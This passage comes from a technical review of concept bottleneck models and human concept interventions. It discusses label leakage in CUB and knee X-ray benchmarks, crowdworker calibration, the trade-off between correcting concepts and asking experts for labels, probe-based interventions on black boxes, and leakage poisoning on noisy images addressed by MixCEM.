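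The stored corrections sometimes differ from what a person would say about the photograph. Most of CUB's black terns have black underparts, but Shin and colleagues point out that a minority have white ones. The stored correction for those birds is still "black", which is false for the image but leads the model to the right species. A birdwatcher who truthfully answered "white" could push the model towards the wrong one.

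Choosing questions by uncertainty makes this problem worse, since a model is often most uncertain about what the image doesn't show. Chauhan and colleagues illustrate CooP with a bird whose wings are closed and whose tail is in shadow. CooP selects questions about the colour under the tail and the shape of the wings. The stored labels contain both answers, but a person looking at the photograph might have to identify the species first and then recall what its wings look like.

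Knee concepts describe individual X-rays, so they don't reveal the grade in the same way. However, Koh and colleagues filled in zeros for patients with low grades, so a "correction" to zero can mean either that a radiologist saw no bone spur or that nobody recorded the feature because the grade was low. In the second case, the correction comes partly from the grade the model is meant to predict, which may account for some of the improvement. The chest X-ray task has a related problem. Its label is "no finding" and its concepts are 13 other observations from the same radiologist's report, so the corrected concepts nearly reveal the label.

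On SkinCon, a more demanding test, the error was still about 29% after Shin and colleagues corrected every concept. They reproduced this effect with artificial data by hiding half of the concepts that determined the label. About 13% of the answers then stayed wrong however many of the remaining concepts they corrected, whereas correcting a complete list of concepts removed every error.

### People in place of stored labels

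In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 crowdworkers, who were not bird experts, to each describe two CUB photographs using all 28 groups of concepts. Participants could split an answer across several options, for example 70% "dagger" and 30% "pointed" for beak shape. About half of the photographs were ones the models usually misclassified.

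Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities roughly matched how often they were right, but a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, participants gave too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones. Some of this comes from rounding, since they tended to leave out minor possibilities and enter 100 when they felt fairly sure. Collins and colleagues judged the answers against species-wide labels, so part of the measured error may also come from photographs that differ from the species' typical appearance.

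Concept embedding models handled these answers poorly when given them as corrections. Some answers fixed a wrong prediction, but others made a right prediction wrong, even when an oracle chose the questions. Training the models on uncertain concept labels reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

Collins and colleagues also reused the confidence ratings from the original CUB annotators, who had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The results depended heavily on the number they substituted for "probably". Corrections based on species-wide averages gave markedly higher accuracy than corrections based on one person's answers about one photograph, which suggests that experiments with stored CUB labels overstate how much a real helper would improve accuracy.

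A person correcting concepts at test time can help only where they are more reliable than the model. The CUB bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues disagree with the species-wide labels on 3 to 4% of the concepts, while the individual workers in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues disagree on about 18%. If one such worker replaced every predicted concept, the number of wrong values would rise about fivefold by this measure. In the CUB models of Shin and colleagues, a single wrong concept raised the species error by 25%.

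*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* reports that the models whose predictions depended most on the named concepts gained the most from true corrections and lost the most from false ones. Concept embedding models lost less because their vectors carry other information about the image.

The crowdworkers' results are weak evidence about radiologists, who know the features they are looking for. Koh and colleagues say their knee results hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but that careful studies with people are needed to show this. Chauhan and colleagues did not test CooP with people either. Thirty practitioners improved the models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, but they did so by choosing which concepts to delete, a different task from describing a patient or a bird.

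### Asking the expert for the answer

An expert who can correct concepts can often supply the label too. A fair comparison would therefore pair the black box with the same expert, who would label some cases directly. One can roughly estimate the result from the stored labels by assuming the expert never makes a mistake.

In knee X-ray grading, correcting two concepts per image lowers the concept bottleneck model's squared error to about 0.09 (0.3²), compared with 0.194 (0.441²) for the black box. The black box's error would also fall to 0.09 if a radiologist graded 54% of the knees and the model graded the rest. For every 100 knees, the radiologist would read 200 concepts or assign 54 grades, so correcting concepts saves time only if reading one takes less than about a quarter as long as assigning a grade. That is possible, because a radiologist examines several features to reach a grade.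 But fewer than 54 grades would be needed if the radiologist graded only the knees on which the black box was least certain.

An ornithologist should name the birds rather than correct concepts, because naming takes far fewer interventions. Suppose a bottleneck model's error falls from 24% to 12% after an expert corrects seven well-chosen groups of concepts per photograph, such as those describing wings, beaks and tails. The black box would also reach 12% if the expert named the species in 31% of the photographs. For every 100 photographs, the expert would provide 31 names instead of correcting 700 concept groups.

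Correcting concepts makes more sense when the person can recognise the concepts but not the label. Many people can report a beak's length without being able to tell 200 species apart, which Koh and colleagues and Chauhan and colleagues both give as a reason to ask about concepts. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, make a similar point about medicine. A doctor could override the model's diagnosis, but the relationship between the findings and the diagnosis may be complicated and unknown to the doctor. The argument is weaker for knee grading, where radiologists assign the grade from the same features.

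### Correcting a black box

Koh and colleagues argued that concept corrections require a bottleneck. They trained linear probes to read the concepts from a black box's internal activations, and the probes got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3 to 4% for the bottleneck models. They added that even an accurate probe wouldn't show how to edit the activations to change one concept without changing others.

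Laguna and colleagues propose a way to do it that needs concept labels only for a small validation set:

1. They train a probe q that predicts the concepts from the activations z at one layer of a finished black box.
2. When a person supplies concept values c′, an optimiser searches for new activations z′ that match those values but stay close to the original ones.
3. The remaining layers compute the label from z′.

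The search in the second step minimises

```
λ × L_c( q(z′), c′ ) + distance(z, z′)
```

where a larger λ enforces the person's values more strictly. With a linear probe for a single concept, the smallest edit that produces a given value moves z straight along the probe's direction. Anything else that the network encodes in that direction changes too, which is the difficulty that Koh and colleagues foresaw.

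Laguna and colleagues therefore also fine-tune the black box to respond well to these edits. They define a model's intervenability as its average loss before a correction minus its average loss afterwards, and add the loss after correction to the training objective. In the simplest version, fine-tuning changes only the layers after z, so the network's internal features stay the same.

On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned black boxes were more intervenable than concept bottleneck models. Intervenability measures how much correction reduces a model's loss, so a model that starts with a higher loss has more to gain, and the score alone doesn't show which model is more accurate after correction. The result is still evidence that black boxes can also benefit from an expert's help. Fine-tuning them also requires far fewer concept labels than training a bottleneck from scratch, because the large training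 set needs none.

### Corrections on noisy images

Expert correction is most useful when the model performs poorly, for instance on a grainy X-ray that a radiologist can still read. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* tested whether corrections still work on such images, using ordinary bottlenecks as well as embedding models and other designs that let information bypass the named concepts. This bypass raises accuracy on clean images, particularly when the concept list is short. The table gives accuracy before any correction.

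| Model | CUB, all concepts, % | CUB, a quarter of the concepts, % | Animals, all concepts, % | Animals, a tenth of the concepts, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| MixCEM | 76.5 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

With a quarter of the concepts, the embedding model was 3 points ahead of the black box on birds, while the ordinary bottleneck was about 15 points behind. The ranking changed when the researchers added random black and white specks to the test images and then corrected the concepts. Even with every concept corrected, the embedding model was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, while the ordinary bottleneck was equally accurate on both.

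The difference comes from what a correction replaces. In an ordinary bottleneck, "present" has the same value for every image, so each correction removes some noise, and correcting every concept removes all of it. An embedding model computes both its "present" and "absent" vectors from the noisy image, so even the right choice gives the label predictor a vector unlike those it was trained on. The paper calls this leakage poisoning.

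One of its baselines is a classifier that receives only the corrected concepts, without the image. A model that also has the image ought to do at least as well. On noisy images, most of the designs that let information bypass the concepts did not reliably do so. In those cases, the user would have been better off using the expert's corrections alone.

MixCEM, the paper's own design, gives each concept a fixed vector and adds a part that depends on the image:

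```
concept vector = fixed part + (1 − H) × image-dependent part
```

H is the entropy of the predicted concept in bits. The image-dependent part keeps 92% of its strength for a concept predicted at 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on noisy images, so MixCEM relies more on the fixed vectors there. In the test with a tenth of the animal concepts, MixCEM was up to about 48% more accurate after correction than the ordinary embedding model, and up to 41% more accurate than the version trained with simulated corrections.

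The advantage also appeared on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds change between training and testing. When the concept list was incomplete and every available concept was corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 points ahead of the embedding model trained with simulated corrections. Without an expert, noise still hurt all of these models badly. With only a quarter of the bird concepts available and specks on 5% of the pixels, MixCEM classified 29.7% of images correctly before correction and the embedding model 24.1%, compared with over 74% for both on clean images. Corrections can recover much of that loss only if the person making them can still see the concepts through the noise.
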